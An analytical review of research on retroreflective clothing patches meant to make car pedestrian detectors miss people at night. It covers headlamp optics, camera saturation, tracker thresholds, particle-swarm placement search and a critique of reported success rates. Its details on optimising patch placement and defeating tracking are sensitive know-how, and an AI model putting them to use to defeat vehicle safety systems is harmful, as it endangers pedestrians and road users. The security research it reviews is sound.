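# Reflective adversarial attacks on night-time pedestrian detection in vehicles

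## How cars look for pedestrians at night, and what the attack claims

Many cars have a forward-facing camera and a program that searches its images for people, so that the car can warn its driver or brake by itself. A reflective adversarial attack tries to make that program miss a pedestrian at night. The pedestrian wears pieces of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source, in this case the car's headlamps. The camera records bright patches on the clothing, and the program no longer marks the wearer as a person.

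Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) make this claim in *Reflective Adversarial Attacks against Pedestrian Detection Systems for Vehicles at Night*, published in the journal *Symmetry*. An earlier attack on traffic signs gave them the idea. Their patches are transparent or match the colour of the garment, and they argue that this keeps anyone from noticing them by day or in dim light. They drew simulated patches into photographs and report success rates between 21% and 94% against four detectors, the programs that find and label objects in an image. The risk these rates imply for a pedestrian depends on everything that happens between the headlamps and the brakes, because a car does not brake on the basis of one photograph.

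### From the headlamp to the brakes

When someone in a dark jacket steps onto an unlit road, the cloth scatters a car's headlamp light in all directions, and only a little returns to the camera. A retroreflective patch returns far more. Chen and colleagues point out that a vehicle camera has a limited dynamic range (it cannot record very bright and very dark areas well in the same image), so the patch looks like a lamp surrounded by darkness.

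The detector takes the image and proposes many candidate boxes. Each box has coordinates, an objectness score for the presence of any object, and a score for each class, such as "person". Confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the class score. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next two steps. The detector discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold, then removes duplicates by keeping only the more confident of any two remaining boxes that overlap too much.

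Overlap has a standard measure, intersection over union (IoU). For two boxes A and B,

IoU(A, B) = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B),

which gives 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Researchers also grade detectors with it. They compare each predicted box with a reference box around the person, the "ground truth", and usually accept a detection only at an IoU of 0.5 or more. A box that fits the top 40% of a pedestrian exactly and leaves out the rest has an IoU of 0.4. It counts as a miss, although it would still give the car something to brake for.

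The detector's confidence seems easier to attack than the position of its box. When Cao and colleagues optimised a patch to spoil only the box's position, the overlap fell only to about 0.6 and the detector still found the person. Chen and colleagues attack confidence by searching for the places on the clothing where bright patches lower it most.

Most detectors follow one of two designs. A single-stage detector such as YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes, classes and confidence for every cell in one pass, which makes it fast. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies and adjusts each one, which takes more computation but is generally more accurate. Chen and colleagues tested two single-stage models (RetinaNet and YOLOv3) and two multi-stage models (Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN). All four are research models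 that anyone can download, not the software of a particular car.

A tracker then links the detections across successive frames. Under the usual rule, described in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the tracker opens a track after detections in H consecutive frames and deletes it after R consecutive frames without one. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses H = 4 and R = 6, the open-source Autoware.AI uses 3 and 5, and one research design uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second, six frames last 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 4 m, and forty frames last 2 seconds, in which it travels about 27 m.

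So an attack can work early, by keeping a track from forming, or late, by interrupting detection for long enough to delete one. The late route is hard. If a patch caused a miss in 60% of frames, each independently of the last, a run of six misses would start at any given frame about 5% of the time, and a run of forty practically never. The same patch would do more harm at first sight, because four detections in a row would come up only about 3% of the time. (Real misses cluster, so these figures only show the scale of the difference.)

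The last steps are planning and braking, which take distance. Wang and colleagues put the shortest stopping distance at about 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. Detecting the pedestrian any closer than that is too late to prevent a collision. The attack therefore has to prevent detection between the point where the detector would normally have found the pedestrian and the point where braking must begin.

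Wang and colleagues ran several existing attacks through such a chain in a driving simulator. They filmed altered stop signs from a real road, measured how often each detector missed them at each distance, and made the simulator drop detections at the same rate. The strongest attack succeeded 71% of the time, averaged over distance, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked well at long range but poorly closer in, where the car still had time to detect the sign and stop.

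An adversarial T-shirt, printed with a pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, caused collisions far more often in the same simulator. Across three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and in 82% after Wang and colleagues redesigned the pattern around the distances that matter. The original shirt led to collisions in 0 to 20% of runs at 25 mph, depending on the detector, and in 60 to 100% at 35 mph. Each combination had only ten runs, and the simulated scene was set at noon on a sunny day.

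The same chain applies to reflective patches, but the collision rates don't, because the effectiveness of a patch that depends on headlamps will vary differently with distance. Chen and colleagues don't give success rates by distance, and without them nobody can simulate their attack this way.

### What counts as a successful attack

An adversarial patch is a piece of material, or in digital tests a piece of an image, optimised to mislead a detector. The printed T-shirt goes back to *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which reports a success rate of 74% in digital tests and 57% in physical ones against YOLOv2, now an old detector. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 86% across several detectors for clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage, though in digital tests the rate dropped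 from 96% at 3 m to 61% at 9 m. Unlike a printed pattern, which is visible all day, a reflective patch stays dull until headlamps strike it. It has no pattern, so the attacker optimises only its position, and the target car's headlamps provide the light, so the attacker needs no projector or laser at the roadside.

Chen and colleagues describe their attack as black-box, meaning it doesn't require knowledge of the target model's internals. Black-box attacks can be query-based or transfer-based. A query-based attack feeds many images to the target and adjusts the patch based on the outputs, which requires a lot of access and may be detected. A transfer-based attack optimises the patch on a substitute model and relies on other models failing in the same way. Chen and colleagues used a transfer-based attack, with YOLOv5 as the substitute.

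Attacks rarely transfer fully from one detector to another. In *AdvReal*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) optimised a printed pattern on YOLOv2 and reached 89% on that detector. The same pattern reached 67 to 78% on five later YOLO versions and 51% on the two-stage Faster R-CNN. Xu and colleagues warn that transfer drops sharply when an attack moves from digital tests to the physical world, so they optimised one of their designs against two detectors at once. A reflective patch is a much cruder disturbance than a printed pattern, so it might transfer better or worse.

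The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images or trials in which the system fails. Chen and colleagues count images that "successfully induce misclassification" and divide by the total number of attacked images. They do not state the confidence or overlap below which a detection counts as a failure, and this choice can greatly change the result. Huang and colleagues tested a plain, unoptimised white patch against YOLOv2. It succeeded in 0.65% of cases when a valid detection needed an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, and in 71% when the required IoU was raised to 0.9.

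Cao and colleagues object that even the usual cut-off of 0.5 exaggerates the danger, because a car would still slow down for a box around somebody's head and shoulders. They propose a stricter measure, under which an attack succeeds only if no predicted box touches the person. One existing patch, made on YOLOv2 and tried on YOLOv3, hid 52% of people by the ordinary measure. It succeeded in 36% of images by the stricter one, even though hiding one person was enough for an image to count as a success.

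They also filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a pedestrian with a printed patch on the chest, starting 20 m away. The longest gap in detection was 0.17, 0.30 or 0.40 seconds (5, 9 or 12 frames) for three older patches and 2.30 seconds (69 frames) for their own. Under the tracker rules above, the older patches might cause a tracker to delete the pedestrian's track with the Apollo or Autoware settings, but not with the 40-frame setting. The 2.30-second gap covered about the last 4 m before contact. A car at 30 mph would have had to start braking nearly four times as far away to stop in time.

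### Deception, accident and darkness

A car may fail to detect a pedestrian in reflective clothing at night because someone placed patches to fool the detector, or because an ordinary safety vest happens to have the same effect. The clothing may also be irrelevant, since people are hard to detect in the dark. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction between natural risks, such as changes in light and weather, and adversarial risks, which come from a malicious person.

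An experiment with the right comparisons can separate these causes. Testing the same person on the same road without reflective material gives the miss rate for darkness alone. Repeating the test with the material in arbitrary or conventional places shows how the material itself changes that rate. Only the difference in miss rate between arbitrary and optimised placement measures deception.

The stop-sign attacks show how leaving out the first comparison can exaggerate an attack's success. The 71% rate against YOLOv2 is an average over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 m, and beyond 20 m that detector did not find the unaltered sign either. Averaged in the same way, the detection rates that Wang and colleagues list for the clean sign give a miss rate of about 66%, so nearly all of the apparent success was the detector's ordinary failure at a distance. The same mistake is easy to make in night-time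 tests of pedestrians, because darkness raises the number of people a detector would have missed anyway. Cao and colleagues guard against it by first removing every image in which the detector finds nobody before the attack.

For the second comparison, tests of printed clothing give a rough idea of scale. In the AdvTiles tests, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate against YOLOv5 of 13% for randomly generated camouflage and 97.5% for the optimised version. On Cao and colleagues' strict measure, patches of random noise scored between 16 and 23%, depending on the detector. A low success rate for an adversarial patch may therefore have little to do with its design. The results for random patterns are not a baseline for retroreflective material under headlamps, which needs its own control with the same patches in arbitrary places.

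The accidental cause may well matter most of the three for road safety. Far more people wear reflective trim than would wear an adversarial patch, and they wear it because they expect it to help cars detect them.

### Who would wear the patches

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants the car to miss a pedestrian at night, which raises the risk of a collision. The attacker knows which camera and headlamps the car has, but not the detector's architecture, parameters or training data. The attacker can also observe how the detector's output changes with the images it receives.

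The attack requires knowing the car's lamps and camera, which is a modest requirement when the attacker targets one model. It is harder to meet on an ordinary street, where cars may differ in their lamps, camera height and software. An attacker who cannot choose the car needs patches that work across all of these, and a test on four detectors covers only the variation in software.

The attacker's motive is the weaker part of the claim. Xu and colleagues and the *AdvTiles* team mainly consider surveillance cameras, which a person may benefit from evading. A pedestrian who evades a car's detector gains nothing obvious and may die, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why anyone would take that risk. Someone who wanted to stage an accident or embarrass a manufacturer would face the same danger, because they would still have to stand in front of the car.

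The threat is easier to believe if the attacker and the wearer are different people, for instance if someone supplies a jacket to a person who knows nothing about the patches. The patches' dull look by day would then help keep the wearer from becoming suspicious. But the attacker would have no control over whether the wearer goes out after dark, which car comes along, how the jacket hangs or which way the wearer faces. A driver may also see the shining jacket and brake. The danger is greatest when the car drives itself or its driver has stopped paying attention, and it then extends to the people in the car and in the traffic behind it.

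## The optics of a reflective patch in headlights

Each of these scenarios requires the patches to reflect enough light into the camera to spoil its image of the wearer. The amount of light that reaches the camera depends on the material and on the camera's position relative to the headlamps.

### How beads and prisms return light

Cloth scatters light over the whole half-sphere in front of it. A mirror reflects a beam in a single direction, so a mirror sewn to a jacket would dazzle a driver only if it faced the car squarely. Retroreflective material sends light back towards the headlamps even when the wearer has turned partly to the side. *Performance of retroreflective road equipment* (Sørensen, 2012), a textbook for Nordic road engineers, gives the returned beam a typical width of 2° to 3° on either side of its axis, compared with 90° for an ordinary surface such as cloth. The returned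 light fills a cone about a thousandth the size of the half-sphere, so the material typically looks 10 to 1,000 times as bright as an ordinary surface.

The reflected beam must spread somewhat to reach the camera. A perfect retroreflector would return all the light to the headlamps, and the camera, which sits higher, would record a dark patch. Sørensen notes that a good prism reflector looks almost black to a person facing it, because they see their own pupils reflected in it.

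In glass-bead material, each bead acts as a lens with an aluminium mirror behind it. Light bends as it enters the bead, reflects off the mirror and leaves roughly the way it came. A sphere focuses light imperfectly, because light passing near its edge focuses at a different depth from light passing through the middle. The beads also vary in size. Both effects widen the returning beam and spread some of the light into a faint halo that reaches 20° or more from the axis. However, bead material works about equally well whichever way up it is, and it tolerates tilting.

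A micro-prism is the corner of a tiny cube on the back of a plastic sheet. Each of its three faces reverses one component of the light's direction, so a ray that strikes all three travels back the way it came. The faces need no metal coating. Light inside the plastic reflects completely at the boundary with air if it strikes at more than sin⁻¹(1/n) from the perpendicular, which is about 40° for a plastic with a refractive index n of 1.55. Light that arrives head-on strikes each face at 54.7°, which is above that limit. If the sheet tilts by about 22° towards one of the faces, that face begins to leak light. In the classic layout, where the prisms sit in opposed pairs, half of them begin to leak at the same tilt.

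A ray that misses one of a prism's faces doesn't return. With triangular prisms, at most two-thirds of the surface returns light. "Full-cube" prisms, which have square faces, use the whole surface when the light arrives head-on, but that share shrinks faster than with triangular prisms as the sheet tilts.

Chen and colleagues chose a full-cube material for their attack, arguing that it returns almost all the light and that micro-prisms outperform glass beads at long distances and steep angles. Sørensen's account supports the claim about distance but counts against the one about steep angles, since the advantage of micro-prisms over beads is greatest head-on and shrinks markedly by 30°. None of the seven sheeting materials in his graph puts more than 40% of the light into the useful part of the beam, though newer products may do better.

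### Measuring the return

The coefficient of retroreflection (R_A) puts a number on the returned light. ASTM (2016), an organisation that publishes technical standards, defines it in a way that comes to

R_A = I / (E · A),

where E is the illuminance at the patch in lux (the light arriving per square metre), I is the luminous intensity that the patch sends towards the observer in candela, and A is the area of the patch in square metres. Intensity divided by area is luminance, the brightness of a surface. So for a patch that faces the lamps, R_A is the luminance it returns per unit of illuminance it receives.

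A patch's R_A varies with its position because it depends on two angles. The entrance angle is the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the patch. The observation angle is the angle between the headlamp and the camera, as seen from the patch. With micro-prisms, R_A can also depend on how far the patch has rotated in its own plane.

For white road-sign materials, Sørensen puts R_A at the centre of the beam at about 75 for "engineering grade" sheeting, in which plastic covers the beads, and above 200 for "high intensity" sheeting, in which the fronts of the beads are in air. Micro-prisms can reach several hundred. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a study of reflective patches on traffic signs, summarises the American standards, which sort sheeting into numbered types. Types I to III are mostly glass-bead materials, and types IV, VIII,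 IX and XI are micro-prism materials. The FHWA, the US highway agency, requires white lettering on green micro-prism signs to keep an R_A of at least 120 in service if the sign is at the roadside, and 250 if it hangs over the road.

Safety clothing also commonly uses glass beads, but they are exposed on the surface. 3M's *Comparison of US and European High Visibility Workwear Standards* lists the 1990s minimums for new material as 330 at the higher performance level and 250 at the lower one, at an entrance angle of 5° and an observation angle of 0.2°. 3M (2026) gives a typical value of 500 at the same angles for most of its current clothing films.

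At those angles, an ordinary safety vest is therefore about as bright as good micro-prism sheeting. If brightness alone could make a detector fail, the vest would do it too, and an attacker would gain little from a special material. The placement of the patches must be what makes the attack adversarial.

### How much brighter than cloth

Suppose the headlamps produce an illuminance E at the pedestrian. A patch facing the lamps has a luminance of about R_A · E. Matt cloth that reflects a share ρ of the light spreads it over the half-sphere in front, which gives a luminance of about ρE/π. Dividing one by the other gives

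brightness ratio ≈ πR_A / ρ.

Dark cloth might reflect 5% of the light (ρ = 0.05). A patch with an R_A of 100 is then about 6,300 times as bright as the cloth around it, or 76 dB as camera engineers define it (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). If R_A is 5, the patch is about 310 times as bright, or 50 dB. Tsuruoka and colleagues use almost the same formula to set the brightness of patches in their computer model, but they compare the patch with a perfectly white matt surface and correct for tilt.

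The strength of the headlamps cancels out of this ratio, but other light does not. Low-beam headlamps emit little light above a cut-off near the horizontal, to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, and an adult's chest is usually above it. According to Sørensen, a clean lamp emits about 75 candela above the cut-off. The thin film of dirt on a lamp in normal use scatters more light upwards and raises this to about 150. Two such lamps light the chest of a pedestrian 30 m away at 2 × 150 / 30² = 0.33 lux.

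Street lighting could easily add 5 lux, which would brighten the cloth sixteenfold but add very little to the light that the patch returns to the car. A ratio of 6,300 to 1 would then drop to about 390 to 1, so the patch has the greatest effect on unlit roads. Even there, the legs are mostly below the cut-off and receive much more light from the headlamps, so a detector may still get a clear image of the trousers.

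A reflective patch produces much less contrast on a traffic sign than on a person, because the sign is usually retroreflective too. A patch with an R_A of 500 on a sign face with an R_A of 100 is only five times as bright as its surroundings. We therefore can't infer from successful attacks on signs how a contrast of thousands to one affects the image of a person.

### What changes as the car approaches

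Most R_A values on data sheets are for an observation angle of 0.2°. Avery Dennison, a sheeting manufacturer, states that for the driver of an ordinary saloon car, the observation angle is 0.2° at about 170 m from the sign and 0.5° at 70 to 80 m. Both distances are consistent with the driver's eyes being roughly 0.6 m from the headlamp.

A camera 0.6 m above the headlamp has nearly the same geometry. The observation angle at a distance of d metres is tan⁻¹(0.6/d), which gives 0.6° at 60 m, 1.1° at 30 m and 2.3° at 15 m. Most cameras sit behind the middle of the windscreen, so each headlamp is also off to one side. A sideways offset of 0.6 m increases the angles to 0.8°, 1.6° and 3.2°.

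The value on a data sheet applies to a car about 170 m away. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake, not counting reaction time. At that distance, the camera is near or beyond the edge of the returned beam.

How fast the return falls off depends on the material. Sørensen gives a reference curve from a draft European standard for road signs, in which the return is proportional to the observation angle raised to the power −1.4, so it drops by a factor of 25 between 0.2° and 2.0°. The curve is a design target, not a measurement. It was chosen because a sign that follows it keeps roughly the same luminance as a car drives towards it.

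The table applies this curve to a clothing material with an R_A of 500 at 0.2°. The camera is directly above the headlamp, and the dark cloth reflects 5% of the light.

| Distance | Observation angle | R_A on the reference curve | Brightness relative to the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 m | 0.2° | 500 | 31,000 to 1 |
| 60 m | 0.6° | 115 | 7,200 to 1 |
| 30 m | 1.1° | 43 | 2,700 to 1 |
| 15 m | 2.3° | 16 | 1,000 to 1 |

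The last row extrapolates the curve slightly past its end at 2.0°. ASTM's test procedure, the *Standard Test Method for Coefficient of Retroreflection of Retroreflective Sheeting*, also covers observation angles only up to 2.0°, so standard measurements are least useful at the short distances where braking becomes urgent.

Under these assumptions, and if the lamps' intensity towards the pedestrian stays constant, the cloth becomes 16 times as bright as the car approaches from 60 m to 15 m, while the patch becomes only a little over twice as bright. The patch and the rest of the body both cover more of the image as the car gets closer. The contrast between patch and cloth is greatest far away, when there is still time for further attempts at detection, and weakest close up.

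A real material can depart from the curve in either direction. Sørensen calculates that no material can average more than 261 within 2° of the axis, because it would then return more light than it received. For a given total of returned light, a brighter centre leaves less for the edges. Micro-prism sheeting tends to have a narrower beam than glass-bead material, so he recommends it for motorway signs that drivers read from far away. At 15 m, a glass-bead material could be brighter than micro-prism sheeting with a higher value on its data sheet.

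Tsuruoka and colleagues calibrated their model at 15 m, which they give as ASTM's standard test distance. In a laboratory, a lamp and light sensor about 5 cm apart give an observation angle of 0.2° at that distance. A car's camera is much farther from its headlights, so its observation angle at 15 m is more than ten times as large. Tests with a camera right beside the lamp will therefore tend to exaggerate how much light the patch returns to a car's camera.

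### Wet, dirty and creased material

Reflective clothing also loses brightness in use. 3M specifies that its clothing films keep an R_A of at least 100 when wet, and the same after 5,000 cycles of abrasion, 7,500 cycles of flexing, folding at −20 °C or the stated number of washes. Most of these films have a specified minimum of 330 when new, so a film can lose 70% of its R_A and still meet the specification. On the reference curve, an R_A of 100 at 0.2° falls to about 3 at 15 m, where the patch is still about 200 times as bright as dark cloth.

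An exposed glass bead bends light because glass and air have different refractive indices. A film of water reduces that difference, so the bead returns less light to the headlamps. In a bulletin on a similar fabric, 3M (2023) states that the initial brightness returns as the material dries. 3M also warns that dirt and grease dim the area they cover, that a coating of oil greatly reduces the returned light, and that fog and smoke scatter the headlamp light. The bulletin includes no measured curves for these effects. Unless water gets in behind them, micro-prisms should be less affected by surface water because their reflecting faces are sealed behind the sheet.

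The effect of creases is harder to judge because the folding test measures how well the material survives a fold, not how it performs while creased on a walking person. A crease turns parts of the patch away from the lamps. Glass beads tolerate this fairly well, but a micro-prism patch can return half as much light when tilted about 22° in an unfavourable direction. Rotation may matter too. The Slovenian Institute for Standardization's *High-visibility warning clothing for professional use* (2007), a since-replaced edition of a European standard, has a separate category for materials whose R_A differs by more than 15% between two positions a quarter-turn apart. On a swinging arm, such a material could brighten and dim from one frame to the next, making it less likely to cause the long, unbroken run of missed detections that leads to a pedestrian's track being deleted.

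### What the camera records

Each pixel of an image sensor collects charge in proportion to the light that reaches it until it saturates, after which it records the same maximum value however much more light arrives. A simple sensor covers a range of perhaps 60 to 70 dB in a single exposure. If the patch and the cloth differ by 76 dB, the camera can expose for the cloth and record the patch as white, or expose for the patch and record the cloth as black. Chen and colleagues base their explanation on this limited range but don't measure it on a vehicle camera.

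Saturation also affects colour, since a red patch looks white once every colour channel has reached its maximum. Tsuruoka and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how often this happens. They chose patch positions for simulated traffic signs in two ways, first assuming that every reflection is white and then using measured colours and brightness. With the dimmest of four materials and the smaller of two patch sizes, using the measured values raised the success rate from 25% to 70%. With the brightest material, it rose only from 75% to 90%. We would expect this if only strong reflections look nearly white, and it suggests that a dull or worn patch should not be modelled simply as a white shape.

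A bright patch can also degrade the image around it. In blooming, charge spills from a saturated pixel into its neighbours, although modern sensors largely prevent this. Glare is harder to prevent because the lens and any dirt on the windscreen scatter some of the light before it reaches the sensor. Suppose 1% of the light from a patch spreads over a surrounding area ten times the size of the patch. At a brightness ratio of 2,700 to 1, the value for 30 m in the table, this stray light is nearly three times as bright as the clothing it covers, so the folds and edges of the clothing appear with much less contrast.

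Glare matters more at a distance because the patch is smaller in the image. Tsuruoka and colleagues simulate a camera with a 12 mm lens and a sensor 7.2 mm wide, with 1,440 pixels across it. A reflective band 5 cm wide, the usual minimum on safety clothing, is about two pixels wide in the image at 60 m and eight at 15 m. A person 1.7 m tall is about 68 pixels high at 60 m, so a halo a few pixels wide could cover much of the torso.

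Automatic exposure could darken the rest of the body, because the camera shortens its exposure when the scene gets brighter, but the effect of a small patch is probably modest. In the same camera, a band 5 cm by 50 cm at 30 m fills about one ten-thousandth of the image. Even if everything else in view were as dark as the cloth, the band would raise the average brightness by only about 28%, and a camera that exposes for the average would cut its exposure by about a fifth. Saturation limits the effect further. A camera set to avoid overexposing bright areas would darken the body much more, as would a large reflective surface close to the car.

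High-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors weaken the argument from saturation. They combine long and short exposures, or use a more and a less sensitive light-collecting area within each pixel. Manufacturers of current automotive sensors commonly quote 120 dB or more, a ratio of a million to one, which is ample for every row of the table. But software usually compresses this range into far fewer brightness levels before the image reaches the detector, and crude compression can still remove detail from the dark clothing. HDR also doesn't reduce glare. How a particular car would respond depends on this whole chain, and a test on ordinary photographs leaves most of it out.

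### Why a detector might fail

Bright patches could break up the outline of a person. If a detector relies on the shape of a head above shoulders and legs, it may not recognize a few detached bright shapes as a pedestrian. The position of the patches should then matter a great deal, and the same area of material should disrupt detection less if placed arbitrarily.

Alternatively, the patches could hide texture. Saturation and glare remove the folds, sleeves and shading that help distinguish a body from its background. The total returned light would then matter more than the exact layout of the patches, and a cleaner lens or better sensor would help detection.

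The detector may also fail because of how it was trained. Night-time pedestrians in reflective clothing are probably rare in most training data, whereas bright shapes against a dark background are common on vehicles, lamps and road signs. The detector might therefore give the person a low score or a different label even when the image is clear. This should be fixable with more training images of reflective clothing, but not with a better camera.

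These explanations can all be true at once. Chen and colleagues' digital results can't separate them, because white patches drawn into a photograph break up the outline, cover the texture and look unfamiliar at the same time. The results do rule out a change in exposure as the cause of those failures, since the patches were added after the camera took the picture.

The same optics could just as well improve detection. At 60 m on an unlit road, dark cloth above the cut-off has a luminance of only about 0.001 candela per square metre, and the detector may well miss a wearer who has no patches. In that case, adding a bright patch can't make the result worse and may make the wearer detectable. At shorter distances, where the detector would have found the wearer from the body alone, the same patch could prevent detection. Whether it does depends on the detector and can't be calculated from brightness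 alone.

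## The simulated attack on pedestrian detectors

Finding out whether a detector misses the wearer requires running it on the images, because brightness alone isn't enough to tell. The main evidence that reflective patches can hide a pedestrian from a car is a table of twelve success rates that Chen and colleagues obtained from altered photographs.

### Drawing a patch into a photograph

Chen and colleagues divide the box around a pedestrian into a grid of 10 × 5 cells, each of which can hold one patch. Boxes around standing people have fairly constant proportions. The CityPersons dataset fixes the width at 0.41 of the height, as Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022). If the grid has ten rows of five cells, each cell on a person 1.7 m tall is about 17 cm high and 14 cm wide.

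Each patch consists of a white rectangle that fills the cell and a round glow that spreads beyond it. The glow starts as a disc around the cell's centre (x_c, y_c):

L(x, y) = 255 if √((x − x_c)² + (y − y_c)²) ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

L is the brightness at the pixel (x, y), and 255 is the highest value in an ordinary digital image. The radius r equals the width of the cell. A Gaussian blur, G_σ, then softens the disc by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The spread of the blur, σ, is half the radius. The finished image is

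I_highlighted = I + α · G_σ(L) / 255 + M,

where I is the original photograph, α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the glow, and M is 255 inside the cell and 0 outside it.

The formula mixes two scales. If the photograph's brightness runs from 0 to 255, the glow adds at most one step, which is too little to see. If it runs from 0 to 1, the glow is clearly visible and the rectangle is white. Chen and colleagues describe a patch that looks like a light source, so they probably used the scale from 0 to 1. They don't state their value of α.

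At full strength, the glow is much larger than the patch. Its disc is twice as wide as the cell and has about 2.6 times the cell's area. Even after the blur, the disc adds about 40% of the full brightness range in the middle of the cell beside it. Ignoring overlaps, thirteen such discs have a combined area about two-thirds that of the pedestrian's box.

The simulated glow grows with the person as the car approaches, but a real halo from a lens or windscreen has a roughly fixed size in the image, so it covers less of the body as the car gets closer. In the camera described earlier, the simulated glow would have a radius of about 6 pixels at 60 m and 22 pixels at 15 m. A halo of 6 pixels is plausible for a very bright patch, but 22 pixels is probably far too large. The simulated patches are also all equally white, regardless of the strength of the headlamps or the angle of the material.

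### Searching for the best positions

There are about 355 billion ways to place 13 patches in 50 cells, far too many to try. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the positions with particle swarm optimisation (PSO), a search method inspired by flocks of birds looking for food. *RFLA* (2023), which describes an attack with reflected light, uses PSO to choose not only the light's position but also its shape, colour and transparency.

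A particle is a candidate solution, and a swarm is a collection of particles that share what they find. In each round, the program tests every particle and then moves it according to two equations:

v_i(t+1) = ω · v_i(t) + c₁ · r₁ · (p_i^best(t) − p_i(t)) + c₂ · r₂ · (p^global(t) − p_i(t))

p_i(t+1) = p_i(t) + v_i(t+1)

Here p_i(t) is the position of particle i in round t, and v_i(t) is its velocity, or how far it moves per round. The inertia weight ω sets how much of its previous velocity the particle keeps. The best position that particle i has found so far is p_i^best, and the best that any particle has found is p^global. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how strongly these two positions attract the particle. The random numbers r₁ and r₂, drawn between 0 and 1, keep the particles from all moving in the same way.

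Suppose one coordinate of a particle is 0.2 and its velocity is 0.1. The particle's own best value is 0.4, and the swarm's best is 0.8. If ω is 0.7 and both c₁r₁ and c₂r₂ are 0.75, the new velocity is 0.07 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.67. The coordinate moves to 0.87, so the particle also explores slightly beyond the swarm's best value.

In their text, Chen and colleagues describe a particle's position as a single cell. Their printed algorithm instead gives each particle one coordinate for every cell and treats these coordinates as scores. The program draws patches on the K cells with the highest scores, where K is the number of patches, and runs YOLOv5s, a small model in the YOLOv5 series. The aim is to maximise

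f(p) = −C(p),

where C(p) is the model's confidence that the pedestrian is there. The algorithm's version makes more sense than the text's, because it tests the patches together. Two patches side by side may do more damage than either would suggest alone.

This search uses only the detector's output, but it has to run the detector many times. Chen and colleagues don't give their own numbers, but 50 particles and 100 rounds, for example, would take 5,000 runs for a single photograph. An attacker could hardly run that many tests on a stranger's car, which explains why Chen and colleagues search on a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the target detector.

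The printed algorithm has several errors. A photograph may show more than one person, so the program must identify the detection that belongs to the wearer. It calculates the overlap (IoU) between each detected box and the wearer's box, but adds every confidence score to its list whatever the overlap. If the detector finds nobody, the list stays empty, so the search has no score for the arrangements that worked best. The last step returns three cells regardless of K. The code that produced the results may not share these errors. If it did ignore the overlap, the search would have worked less well in crowded scenes, and the attack would look weaker than it could be.

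In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search for thermal cameras. They fixed squares of insulation inside a jacket, where the squares block body heat and appear black to the camera. As in the reflective attack, the squares have no pattern, so only their arrangement can be optimised. Their search handles the overlap correctly by discarding every detection that overlaps too little with the wearer, then lowering the highest remaining score.

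They also optimised one arrangement for many views by varying the background, turning the simulated wearer through a full circle, changing the distance between 2.5 and 5 m and shifting the squares slightly at random. Chen and colleagues' algorithm takes one photograph as input, so it can choose a new arrangement for each photograph, but a real jacket can't rearrange its patches as the wearer turns. Chen and colleagues don't mention fixing one arrangement for all their test images. If they used a different arrangement for each image, their success rates overstate what any single jacket could achieve.

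Some of the 50 cells may not contain clothing either, because a pedestrian's box includes the face and some background beside the head and legs. Chen and colleagues say the patches go on clothing, but they describe no step that excludes the other cells. A white cell beside the neck could help hide the outline of the head, but no jacket could reproduce that cell.

### The results on four detectors

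Chen and colleagues trained all four detectors on COCO, a general collection of more than 330,000 photographs with 80 categories of object. They then gave the detectors ten more rounds of training (fine-tuning) with an added set of 400 images. Half of these showed low-light scenes, and the other half simulated car headlights at night.

They tested the attack on 240 frames from their own night-time videos of pedestrians and 400 images with pedestrians from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Each attack used 13 patches. The table gives the attack success rates.

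| Training | Test images | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Own night-time frames | 83.2% | 36.7% | 37.7% | 34.0% |
| COCO and fine-tuning | Own night-time frames | 67.0% | 21.1% | 29.2% | 25.1% |
| COCO and fine-tuning | KITTI | 93.6% | 23.6% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

RetinaNet is far more vulnerable than the other detectors. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as particularly effective against single-stage detectors, but YOLOv3 is also single-stage, and its results resemble those of the two multi-stage detectors. YOLOv3 is also the closest relative of YOLOv5s, the model used in the search, so it should have been the easiest target if the search had found a weakness specific to the YOLO family. The printed patterns in *AdvReal* did transfer better to other YOLO versions than to Faster R-CNN. The different result here suggests that RetinaNet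 is fragile in some more general way.

The table has no success rate for YOLOv5s itself, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect was lost in transfer.

It is also unclear what the percentages are based on. Chen and colleagues define the success rate as the share of adversarial examples that mislead the detector. With one example per frame, 240 frames could give 82.9% or 83.3%, but not 83.2%. With one example per image, 400 images could give only multiples of 0.25%, so 93.6% is impossible. Nine of the twelve rates are impossible on this basis. The examples may have been individual pedestrians, several of whom can appear in one image, or Chen and colleagues may have excluded some images.

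Frames from the same video are also not independent, because they show the same person in the same place moments apart. Chen and colleagues say that the frames cover various locations and pedestrians, but not how many of each. If the 240 frames came from 12 clips of 20 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same clip, they would carry about as much information as 23 independent images. The margin of error on a rate of 37% would then be about 20 percentage points either way, compared with 6 for 240 independent images. RetinaNet would still stand out, but the small differences between the other three detectors could easily be due to chance.

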